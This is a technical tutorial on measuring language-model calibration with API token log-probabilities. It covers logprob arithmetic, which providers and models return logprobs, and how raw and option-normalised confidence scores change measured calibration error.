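# Measuring Language Model Calibration with API Token Probabilities

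## Token probabilities, closed models and calibration

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token can be a short word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single letter. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can read the probability of every token at every position. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through an application programming interface (API), which accepts text and returns text. Some APIs also return the probabilities of a few tokens. Outsiders can use these to test the model's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it gives its answers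 match how often those answers are right.

Outsiders have a reason to measure calibration themselves. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They call the review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

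### From logits to log-probabilities

At each position the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token likelier, but logits can be negative and their sum has no particular meaning. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary $V$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in V} e^{z_j}}$$

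Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. The probabilities each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens or more, but this example uses four. With logits of 2.0, 0.0, −0.5 and −1.5, the exponentials are 7.39, 1.00, 0.61 and 0.22. They sum to 9.22, so the first token's probability is 7.39 / 9.22, or 0.80.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
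|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.0 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| A | 0.0 | 0.11 | −2.22 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.07 | −2.72 |
| D | −1.5 | 0.02 | −3.72 |

The last column shows the log-probabilities, or logprobs, that an API reports. A logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a token at one position. Exponentiating it recovers the probability, so a logprob of −0.22 gives $e^{-0.22} \approx 0.80$. A logprob of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1, −0.69 to 0.50, −2.30 to 0.10 and −4.61 to 0.01. The probability of a longer string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Such products soon become tiny, which makes logarithms more convenient. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that one can add the logprobs and exponentiate the sum.

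Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives a token's logprob, $\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token at that position. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, describes this as a shift of all logits by a shared constant, which is 2.22 in the table. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave the probabilities and logprobs unchanged. The difference between two tokens is the same in logits and logprobs, so B leads A by 2.0 in both columns.

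### What an API call shows

OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes a typical call. The caller sends a list of messages, turns on the `logprobs` option and sets `top_logprobs` to a number from 0 to 20. The response contains the text of the reply and the logprob of each token in it. It also lists the most likely tokens at each position with their logprobs, sometimes fewer than the number requested. In the page's sample, the user's message is "Hello!" and the reply begins with "Hello", which has a logprob of −0.317. The listed alternative, "Hi", has a logprob of −1.319. These convert to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which leaves about half a percent for every other token in the vocabulary combined.

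The caller can only infer that half a percent by subtracting the listed probabilities from one. The response gives probabilities for the tokens the model wrote and the most likely alternatives at each position. It leaves out the logits, the probabilities of the prompt tokens, and the exact sequence of tokens that the model read. Someone with the weights can feed in any candidate answer and read the probability of each of its tokens, whether or not the model would have written that answer. *JET* (2026) scores candidate answers in this way, with the full vocabulary in the denominator of the softmax.

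### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

*Calibration*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, uses the example of a forecast that gives a 90% chance of rain tomorrow. A single dry day can't show whether the forecaster is calibrated, so the test uses all the days that followed such a forecast. The forecaster is calibrated at 90% if it rained on nine in ten of those days, and overconfident if it rained on only six in ten.

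The definition carries over to any system that gives an answer and a confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

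The probability on the left is taken over a population of questions, so calibration is a property of a model and a set of questions together. The same model can be calibrated on school geography and overconfident on tax law. Testing calibration therefore requires many questions with known answers. Even then, almost no two answers have exactly the same confidence, so the usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers with similar confidence before comparing confidence with accuracy.

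Accuracy is a different property: the share of answers that are right, whatever the confidence. A model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 0.30 is calibrated and poor. Ranking is different again. It concerns whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, and its usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. Here are three invented models, each right on 70 of 100 questions:

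| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 on all 100 answers | 70% | Yes | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.90 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.50 on the other 50 (25 right) | 70% | Yes | 0.74 |
| Z | 0.99 on 70 answers (all right), 0.95 on 30 (all wrong) | 70% | No | 1.00 |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of Model X, which is perfectly calibrated but whose confidence doesn't help a user find its 30 mistakes. With Model Z, a user who sends every answer below 0.97 to a human checker catches all the errors, but a user who reads 0.95 as a 5% risk of error is wrong every time. Users sorting answers for review need confidence that ranks correct answers above wrong ones, while users weighing an answer's likely harm against its likely benefit need confidence that is accurate as a probability.

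### Base models, chat models and stated confidence

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Given a question, it continues the text, perhaps with an answer and perhaps with more questions. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses that chat-trained models also work by continuing a sequence of tokens.

Preference fine-tuning further trains a language model to give replies that people, or a model of people's choices, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a separate reward model is trained to predict their choices, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its replies higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared replies, without a separate reward model. Whether preference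 fine-tuning harms calibration is one of the main questions that outsiders use API probabilities to study.

A chat template is the set of role markers and special tokens that software wraps around messages before the model reads them. According to Hugging Face, the common roles are the user, the assistant (the model) and the system, which carries general instructions. The scoring context is all the text before the token whose probability is read. With a closed model, the caller controls the messages but only part of this context, because the provider applies the template on its own servers.

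Verbalized confidence is a probability or degree of certainty that the model writes as part of its reply. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives the example of a model that answers 952 − 55 with 897 and adds a confidence of 61%. Any model that writes text can produce verbalized confidence, even if its API returns no logprobs. Verbalized confidence can disagree with the token probabilities, and either may be better calibrated.

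### Why multiple-choice questions suit the measurement

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) pose a multiple-choice question about who was the first president of the United States, with the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the letter alone identifies the option. A letter is normally one token. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that each letter from A to J is one token in all the main tokenizers it used (a tokenizer splits text into tokens). The whole answer is then at one position, and its probability is a single entry in the returned list.

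When a model answers in free text, no single token probability gives its confidence, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that if the question is which North American nation has the most people, "USA", "United States" and "United States of America" are all correct and share the same finite probability. If a model gave them 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15 (invented figures), it would have put 0.90 on the right country, but anyone who took the 0.45 on its likeliest string as its confidence would think it was unsure.

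When a claim can be worded in only a few ways, adding up the probabilities of those wordings would correct for the probability being split among them. For a complex claim, as Lin and colleagues note, there are too many possible paraphrases to list, and it is hard to decide which ones count. Long answers also tend to look less probable than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number that is at most 1. Some researchers correct for length by taking the $T$-th root of the probability of an answer with $T$ tokens. This makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but the result is no longer the probability of the answer.

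Questions with lettered options test whether a model can choose the right answer from a list, which is easier than recalling it, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The letter also has to come first in the response. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the first token belongs to that reasoning, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* warns that first-token probabilities do not measure the probability of the final answer that follows.

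### A tendency to output a token

A probability of 0.80 on the letter B means that if software drew the next token many times from this distribution, about 80% of the draws would be B. This probability measures the model's tendency to output B, which need not equal its degree of belief that option B is true.

Training explains part of the gap. A base model learns by raising the probability of the token that came next in its training text. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that, in expectation, this kind of loss is lowest only when the predicted distribution matches the true one. For a language model, the true distribution is how often each token follows that kind of passage in text. This frequency should track the truth closely in a printed answer key, but it does not in text that repeats a popular myth. This gives some reason to expect calibrated probabilities on exam-like questions,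 but does not guarantee them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) makes the general point that neither next-token training nor preference optimisation requires the probability of an answer to match how often it is right.

The prompt can change an answer's probability too. If five worked examples precede the question and the answer to each is A, the model may assign more probability to A for reasons unrelated to the question. It may also assign some probability to an opening bracket or the word "The", which reflects uncertainty about format and doesn't show which option the model would go on to choose.

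An example in OpenAI's guide shows that a model can be highly confident in a wrong answer. The model receives an article on Ada Lovelace and has to judge whether it contains enough information to answer a given question in full. The guide lists a question about her work with Charles Babbage as only partly covered, but the model output "True" with a probability of 99.59%. The guide notes that confidence measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct.

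Good calibration may be evidence of something like belief, but this is unsettled. Kadavath and colleagues argue that a model with calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?" must know something about what it knows. Lin and colleagues describe how a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Researchers can measure calibration without settling this, because they only need to test whether the probability predicts correctness, which they do by counting correct answers.

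### The steps of the measurement

1. Check that the API returns logprobs for the model in question, and how many tokens it lists at each position.
2. Collect multiple-choice questions with known answers. Write a prompt that shows the lettered options and asks for the letter only, and keep everything around the question the same throughout.
3. Send each question and request one output token, together with as many of the likeliest tokens as the API allows.
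4. Find the entries that stand for options and exponentiate their logprobs. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which simulates survey answers, does this with the top 20 tokens and sets aside those that match no option.
5. Take the most probable option as the model's answer. Divide its probability by the summed probability of all valid options to get the option-normalised confidence. Record the missing mass as well, which is one minus the summed probability of the returned tokens, because an option that did not make the list is somewhere inside it.
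6. Mark each answer right or wrong against the key.
7. Group the answers by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with its accuracy, and compute AUROC separately.
8. Repeat with other prompts and other treatments of the missing options. If the result holds, compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, or token probabilities with verbalized confidence.

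## Checking what an API returns

The first step is to find out whether the API returns logprobs for the model being tested. This depends on the model, the endpoint (the address that receives the request) and the request settings. Availability also changes over time, so a paper's description of an API can be out of date within months.

### OpenAI's documented limits

OpenAI limits the list to 20 tokens. It also warns on its reference page for the Chat Completions endpoint (version of 4 October 2026) that support for parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Reasoning models write hidden working before their visible reply. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this they write, and on some models the value `none` turns it off.

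According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* (version of 25 November 2026), developers have to remove `logprobs`, `top_logprobs` and `temperature` from their requests unless reasoning effort is `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models the guide ranks highest for complex work, don't have that setting, so outsiders can't get logprobs from them. The launch entry for Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog*, dated 3 September 2026, also explicitly rules out logprobs for that model. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have the setting, and the guide implies but doesn't state that logprobs work on them with reasoning off. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which endoflife.date, a community-run tracker of software lifetimes, lists as released on 17 November.

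GPT-6.1 Terra's default reasoning effort is medium, so calibration measured with reasoning off (`none`) describes a configuration that users get only if they request it. With reasoning on, the model may be more accurate, and its calibration may be better or worse.

The reasoning setting also affects requests for a single output token. OpenAI's output limit, `max_completion_tokens`, counts hidden reasoning tokens as well as visible ones, so with reasoning on, a limit of one leaves no room for both the reasoning and the answer.

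### What users found in 2026

Users who tried the GPT-5 models in the first half of 2026 found that support for logprobs was inconsistent even with reasoning off. They mostly tested the Responses endpoint, which OpenAI recommends for new projects. The caller requests logprobs there through an entry in the `include` parameter and sets the number of alternatives with `top_logprobs`.

In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user compared GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 under different combinations of the two parameters:

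- With `include` alone, all four models returned logprobs. Another user found that GPT-5.4 models gave only the logprob of each token in the reply, with an empty list of alternatives.
- With `top_logprobs` alone, the requests succeeded but the responses contained no logprobs.
- With both, GPT-5.1 worked with up to five alternatives. The other three models produced server errors when the user asked for two or more.

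When a model returns the probability of only its most likely token, researchers can't compute an option-normalised confidence because they don't have the probabilities of the other answer options. The fault was at least partly temporary, since a later post in the same thread reports that GPT-5.4 had begun accepting requests for 20 alternatives, although GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

The error messages in the thread help distinguish a refused request from a server fault. A request with reasoning on should return error 400 with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Error 403 means the caller isn't allowed to request logprobs from that model. Error 500 is a general server failure, so the request may be worth retrying another day.

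Structured outputs caused a different problem. This setting forces the reply to fit a format that the caller defines, which would be a convenient way to get a bare option letter. In another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user sent "Hello!" to GPT-5.1 with and without such a format. The response had logprobs for nine tokens without the format and none with it. In the same user's tests, GPT-4.1 returned logprobs under structured outputs. Individual replies can also lack logprobs. In *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a thread with Bryan_Ryder, one user attributes some cases to the model calling a function instead of writing text.

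These reports come from individual users, and OpenAI may have since fixed the faults. They are still a good reason to check the contents of a response as well as whether the request succeeded.

### Google and other providers

Gemini 2.5 Flash returns logprobs, but by late August 2026 Google's newer models had stopped returning them. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a July 2025 post on Google's developer blog, explains how to request them from Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The caller turns on `response_logprobs` and sets `logprobs` to a number from 1 to 20. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the user J_Kvt reported getting no logprobs from either model on Vertex AI or AI Studio, Google's other route to the API, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still worked. A reply described this as the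 intended behaviour for all 3.X models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a reference page, but this one agrees with what J_Kvt saw.

Whether an API returns logprobs can depend on the endpoint as well as the model. Google also runs an endpoint that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, by Jiri_Podivin, reports that this endpoint rejected `logprobs` as an unknown field when used with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. After such an error, it makes sense to try the provider's own request format before concluding that logprobs are unavailable for the model.

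Papers contradict one another about what the Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek APIs return. For those providers, the current API reference and a test request are more reliable than a paper.

| Model | Logprobs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not with reasoning on; apparently available at `none` | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Partial, with reasoning off | User tests, by May 2026 |
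| GPT-4.1 | Yes, including under structured outputs | User test, by March 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, up to 20 alternatives | Dong; J_Kvt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | J_Kvt, August 2026 |

Neither OpenAI's pages nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason for the limits. One likely reason is that logprobs reveal facts about a model that its developer wants to keep private. A model computes all its logits at a position from a single internal vector, which has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. Logits from many prompts therefore vary in only as many independent directions as the vector has entries, and an outsider who collects enough logits can estimate the vector's length. Researchers have done this through APIs that returned the top few values and let callers bias particular tokens. Another possible reason is to make copying harder, since a competitor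 can train a model to imitate another model's replies, and probabilities provide more information for that training than the text alone.

### A test to run first

A few dozen requests are enough to establish what an API returns and what the numbers mean.

1. Send one four-option question that asks for the letter only, with the settings planned for the full study. Check that the response lists alternatives as well as the chosen token.
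2. Exponentiate the listed logprobs and add them up. Apart from rounding, the total should be at most 1.
3. Do the same with a prompt that has many reasonable answers, such as a request for any English noun. Twenty tokens should rarely cover everything the model might write, so the total should usually fall below 1.
4. Send the first question 20 times without changing anything, and note how much each option's probability varies.
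5. Change the temperature and see whether the logprobs change.
6. Save the complete responses, together with the model name and snapshot, the endpoint, all the settings and the date.

An example from Dong's guide illustrates the second step. A model classifies a lukewarm restaurant review as "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, ahead of "Positive" at −4.8219 and "Negative" at −5.6293. These convert to 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which add up to 0.990, so about 1% of the probability lies outside the list. A common mistake is to count the chosen token twice, because the response gives it both by itself and among the most likely tokens. In this example, the total would then be 1.97. A total of exactly 1 for every prompt, including the open-ended one, is also a warning sign. The provider has then probably rescaled the listed probabilities, which hides the probability outside the list.

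#### Temperature

Temperature is a number that makes the choice of tokens more or less random. The software divides every logit by it before applying the softmax, so a temperature of 2 flattens the distribution and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens it. An API could report logprobs computed with or without this division. Logprobs computed without it are usually better for calibration studies, because otherwise the caller's temperature setting changes the model's apparent confidence.

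The difference between two tokens' logprobs shows which values the API reports. In the four-token example of the previous section, B led A by 2.0. At a temperature of 2, that lead should stay the same if the API reports values from before the division and halve if it reports values from after it:

| Temperature | API reports values from | Logprob of B | Logprob of A | Difference | Probability of B |
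|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before or after | −0.22 | −2.22 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Before | −0.22 | −2.22 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | After | −0.60 | −1.60 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

If the logprobs don't change, the API may also have ignored the temperature. One user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suspected that OpenAI was accepting the parameter for some GPT-5 models and then dropping it. Counting how often the replies differ at each temperature can show whether the API is applying it. According to OpenAI's reference, the parameter `n` allows up to 128 replies to one request. In the example, about 20 of 100 replies should differ from B at a temperature of 1, and about 45 at a temperature of 2. If the replies become more varied while the logprobs stay the same, the API is applying the temperature but reporting logprobs from before that step. The setting `top_p` should stay at 1 throughout, because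 lower values drop the least likely tokens before sampling, which would distort the counts.

Comparing the counts at a temperature of 1 with the listed probabilities also tests whether the software samples from those probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a forum user claims that OpenAI calculates logprobs for display separately, in a way that hides special tokens. The user offers no evidence, but a large mismatch between the probabilities and the counts would be some evidence for the claim.

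#### Variation between runs

Identical requests can return different logprobs. OpenAI's `seed` parameter is meant to make repeated requests return the same result, but OpenAI promises only a best effort and now marks the parameter as deprecated.

When reasoning is off, the model computes the distribution at the first output position from the prompt alone, before the software picks any token. The same prompt should therefore give the same list whichever token is picked, so randomness in sampling can't explain a difference. The difference may instead come from rounding. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and servers that process many customers' requests together may change that order. The provider may also have changed the software or the model. In its API reference, OpenAI tells callers to watch a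 response field called `system_fingerprint` for changes on its side.

A small change in logprob rarely affects a conclusion. If B's logprob moves from −0.22 to −0.25, for example, its probability falls from 0.80 to 0.78. But when two options are nearly tied, an equally small change can swap the model's answer and make a correct response wrong. If the 20 repeats vary noticeably, researchers can send every question several times and average each option's probability. Repeating a sample of the questions on another day shows whether the system has drifted.

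### Model versions and retirement

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, such as `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. A shorter name may be an alias that the provider can switch to a new snapshot. OpenAI's changelog lists updates to the model behind `chat-latest` in June, August and October 2026, so three studies that used `chat-latest` that year could have tested three different models.

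Some newer models have no dated snapshot. OpenAI's reference pages for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra give default snapshot names without dates. A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, so the date of every run should be recorded. On 25 September 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a bug that had impaired image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised developers whose applications use images to rerun their evaluations. That bug should not have affected text-only calibration tests.

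Model retirement is a bigger obstacle to repeating published work. OpenAI had announced that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo would shut down on 23 October 2026. The tracker endoflife.date lists all three as ended on that day, and by 18 November they no longer appeared in OpenAI's table of upcoming shutdowns. Many published calibration measurements used these models, and other researchers can no longer repeat them through the standard API. OpenAI says developers may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. The tracker also lists two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, as ended on 28 September 2026. Their loss makes it harder for outsiders to compare a closed model before and after preference fine-tuning.

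OpenAI plans to shut down more of the models that return logprobs: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. It announced the January date on 14 October, three months ahead, although the announcement page gives six months as the normal minimum notice for generally available models. Anyone planning a study can look for a `shutdown_date` field in the list of models that OpenAI's API returns.

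Aliases can make deprecation notices unclear. When OpenAI posted its *Deprecation notice* for the 2026 shutdowns, a forum user pointed out that it named `gpt-4-turbo` but not the dated snapshot behind it. OpenAI's October reference listed the same shutdown date for both. A paper that names only the alias similarly leaves readers unsure which version its results describe.

Once a provider retires a closed model, the saved responses are the only evidence of its token probabilities. If researchers publish the full lists of logprobs along with the prompts and answer key, others can recompute the calibration error with different bins or a different treatment of missing options, which they couldn't do from a table of final scores. Researchers can also run the same test on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can keep, so that at least part of the study remains repeatable.

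## Turning option log-probabilities into a confidence score

Turning an API's list of likely tokens into a confidence score takes only simple arithmetic, but researchers must choose which tokens to count and what to divide by. These choices can greatly change the calibration error measured for the same responses.

### Finding the letter

A single-letter reply is the easiest to score. For the baseline prompt in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee ask for "only the letter of the correct option" and end with "Answer:". If the caller also limits the output to one token, the response has only one position where log-probabilities need to be read.

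When the option letter comes later in the reply, the researcher has to find its position. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had models complete a fixed sentence beginning "The correct answer is:" and then recorded the probability of the letter that followed. In freer text, code that looks for the first valid letter can mistake the article "A" for option A. In questions with ten options, the token "I" is ambiguous even at the first position, because it could be option I or the start of "I think".

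*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) first extracted the final answer from the text, then looked for the matching token. If extraction failed or the API returned no valid logprobs, it recorded the confidence as missing. This is safer than guessing, because a probability from the wrong position looks just like a real score.

### Adding up the spellings

Most tokenizers have separate tokens for a letter with and without a space before it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1, where "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. Both forms can appear in the same list, and they may look identical on screen. One list in OpenAI's logprobs guide seems to contain "Technology" twice, with logprobs of 0.0 and −18.75. The `bytes` field in the response shows whether two such tokens differ by a space, which is byte 32. "B" is byte 66, while " B" is bytes 32 and 66.

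The software picks only one token at each position, so "B" and " B" are mutually exclusive outcomes and their probabilities can be added. Logprobs have to be converted to probabilities first. Adding the variants can change which option is most likely. If "B" has a probability of 0.40, "A" has 0.35, " A" has 0.12 and " B" has almost none, the most likely token is "B" but the most likely option is A, with 0.47.

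The safest matching rule is to strip the spaces from each token and accept it only if what remains is a single valid option letter. A rule based only on a token's first character would count "Answer" towards option A and "Because" towards option B. The scoring rule that Karmakar and Chatterjee describe begins with a first-character test, so it may miscount words in this way when a model starts its response with one. A lone opening bracket should not count towards any option, because any letter could follow it.

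*Mind the Gap* shows that the way a space is tokenized can change a model's measured calibration. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, ending the prompt either with "Answer:" and reading " B", or with "Answer:" plus a space and reading "B". On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the base model Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.017 when the space was part of the letter's token and 0.074 when it was part of the prompt. The instruction-tuned version had an ECE of about 0.20 either way. Merging tokens from one list would not remove the difference, because the two prompts are separate scoring contexts. Merging only ensures that the score includes both spellings when the model might write either.

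### From one record to one number

Suppose a model answers a four-option question and the API returns these six tokens for the first position:

| Token | Logprob | Probability | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B" | −0.22 | 0.803 | B |
| "A" | −2.30 | 0.100 | A |
| "The" | −3.00 | 0.050 | No option |
| " B" | −4.20 | 0.015 | B |
| "C" | −4.61 | 0.010 | C |
| "D" | −5.50 | 0.004 | D |

The token "B" has a probability of 0.80, and adding the probability of " B" brings option B to 0.818. The four options total 0.932, and dividing B's 0.818 by that total gives 0.88. All the tokens in the list total 0.982, which leaves a missing mass of 0.018. Some of that could belong to other spellings of the options, and in other records the list may omit an option entirely.

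In symbols, let $T_o$ be the set of listed tokens that spell option $o$, and $\ell_t$ the logprob of token $t$. The option probability is

$$p(o) = \sum_{t \in T_o} e^{\ell_t}.$$

With $O$ the set of valid options and $o^*$ the most probable one, the two confidence scores are

$$c_{\text{raw}} = p(o^*), \qquad c_{\text{norm}} = \frac{p(o^*)}{\sum_{o \in O} p(o)}.$$

The raw score $c_{\text{raw}}$ is the probability that the model writes this letter here. The option-normalised score $c_{\text{norm}}$ is the probability that the model writes this letter, given that it writes one of the options. If we drew 1,000 first tokens from the distribution in the table, about 818 would be B, 114 would be another option and 68 would be something else. The raw score is 818 out of 1,000, and the option-normalised score is 818 out of the 932 draws that gave an option.

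*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes the second calculation as a softmax over the option logprobs. When each option is a single token, this is the same as dividing each option's probability by the sum of all the options' probabilities.

The confidence score must be the probability of the answer being graded. At a temperature of 1, the model in this example would write A about one time in ten. When it does, a researcher who grades the written letter should use A's probability, which is 0.10 raw or 0.11 normalised. Recording B's 0.88 instead would make the model look more overconfident than it is. The researcher could also ignore the written letter and always grade the most probable option, using that option's probability.

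### How much the choice of score matters

Published studies use both scores. Bentegeac and colleagues used raw probabilities because they wanted the simplest measure available to users. *Mind the Gap* and *Instinct vs. Reflection* use normalised ones. Researchers may report either as "token-probability ECE", so two figures with the same name may not be comparable.

Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the difference between the raw and normalised scores in May 2026. They tested open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and this comparison uses their five main models, all instruction-tuned: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The five datasets cover film review sentiment (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), news topics (AG News), school science (ARC-Challenge) and harder questions with ten options (MMLU-Pro). They gave every model the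 same 500 examples from each dataset under five prompt variants. For each of the 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, they computed the ECE with both scores.

The ECE values from the raw and normalised scores differed by 0.149 on average (95% confidence interval 0.118 to 0.184). The median difference was only 0.065, but 24% of combinations differed by more than 0.20. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B on SST-2 with changed output-format instructions, where the ECE was 0.891 with the raw score and 0.066 with the normalised one. The model's confidence therefore appears either almost useless or fairly well calibrated, depending on which score is used.

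Such large differences are possible because the raw score equals the normalised score multiplied by the total probability of the options. When that total is close to 1, the scores agree. When the model is likely to begin with something other than an option, the total is small and so is every raw score, even if the model strongly prefers one option to the rest. Here is what happens to an invented model that always divides its option probability as in the record above and is right 88% of the time:

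| Total probability of the options | Normalised score | Raw score | Gap between raw score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

Mistral-7B's result must be mostly of this kind. Normalising can only raise a score, so if the raw scores had been far too high, the normalised ones would have been at least as bad. The model must have assigned very little raw probability to the option letters while still choosing the right one most of the time. Most of the probability was probably on a token that begins the requested format.

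The average difference was largest, at 0.247, for prompts with three worked examples. Karmakar and Chatterjee attribute this to probability spreading over reasoning words or letters from the examples. Letters from the examples can explain the difference only if they are not valid options for the question, because normalising keeps the probability of every valid option. Their study covers small open models, and the differences may be smaller for large closed models that more reliably follow the instruction to write one letter.

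### Choosing between the scores

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend the normalised score because it is easier to compare between papers and between datasets with different numbers of options. It is also closer to what most calibration studies are meant to measure, whether the model's preference among the answers predicts which one is right. The raw score also depends on whether the model follows the requested format.

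Normalising can hide problems, though. If the options' probabilities add up to only 0.05, the normalised score depends on tokens that the model would rarely write, and their proportions may not predict the answer it would give in its usual format. If the rest of the probability is on "I" because the model would write "I can't tell from this information", normalising turns a likely refusal into a confident answer. If a study allows the model to decline, declining should be one of the options.

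Normalising can change how answers rank by confidence, so it can affect AUROC as well as calibration. Suppose one answer has a raw score of 0.60 and the option probabilities for its question sum to 0.60, while another has a raw score of 0.80 and a sum of 1. The second answer ranks higher on raw scores, but after normalising, the first ranks higher, with 1.00 against 0.80.

A sensible default is to use the normalised score for the main result and report the raw score's ECE and the average total probability of the answer options alongside it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* uses the raw score, and its scores can't be normalised because its API requests return only one top token.

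Some older results are effectively normalised, although the researchers never divided by a total. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, used the API's `logit_bias` setting to add 25 to the logits of the option letters. Adding the same number to each letter's logit leaves the letters' proportions unchanged but multiplies their weight relative to all other tokens by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. If the API computes logprobs after adding the bias, a letter's raw probability nearly equals its option-normalised probability. Among GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability. Bentegeac and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on medical exam questions, but with unnormalised probabilities, so the two papers' calibration figures are not directly comparable.

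### Scoring the full text of an option

Letters are not the only way to score an answer. The alternatives need different probabilities from the API:

| Score | Probabilities needed | Available from a closed API? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw letter score | The letter the model wrote | Yes, if it returns logprobs at all |
| Option-normalised letter score | Every option letter at one position | Yes, if all the options are in the list |
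| Full text of the model's own answer | Every token of that answer | Yes |
| Full text of every option | Every token of options the model didn't write | Normally no |
| Probability of "True" | "True" or "False" in a second reply | Yes |

When researchers score the full text of each option, correcting for length can change which option scores highest. Suppose a model gives "Mercury" a probability of 0.30 as a single token, and gives the three tokens of "The planet Venus" probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.60. The product for the longer answer is 0.27, so "Mercury" scores higher. Taking the cube root to correct for length raises this to 0.65, so "The planet Venus" scores higher.

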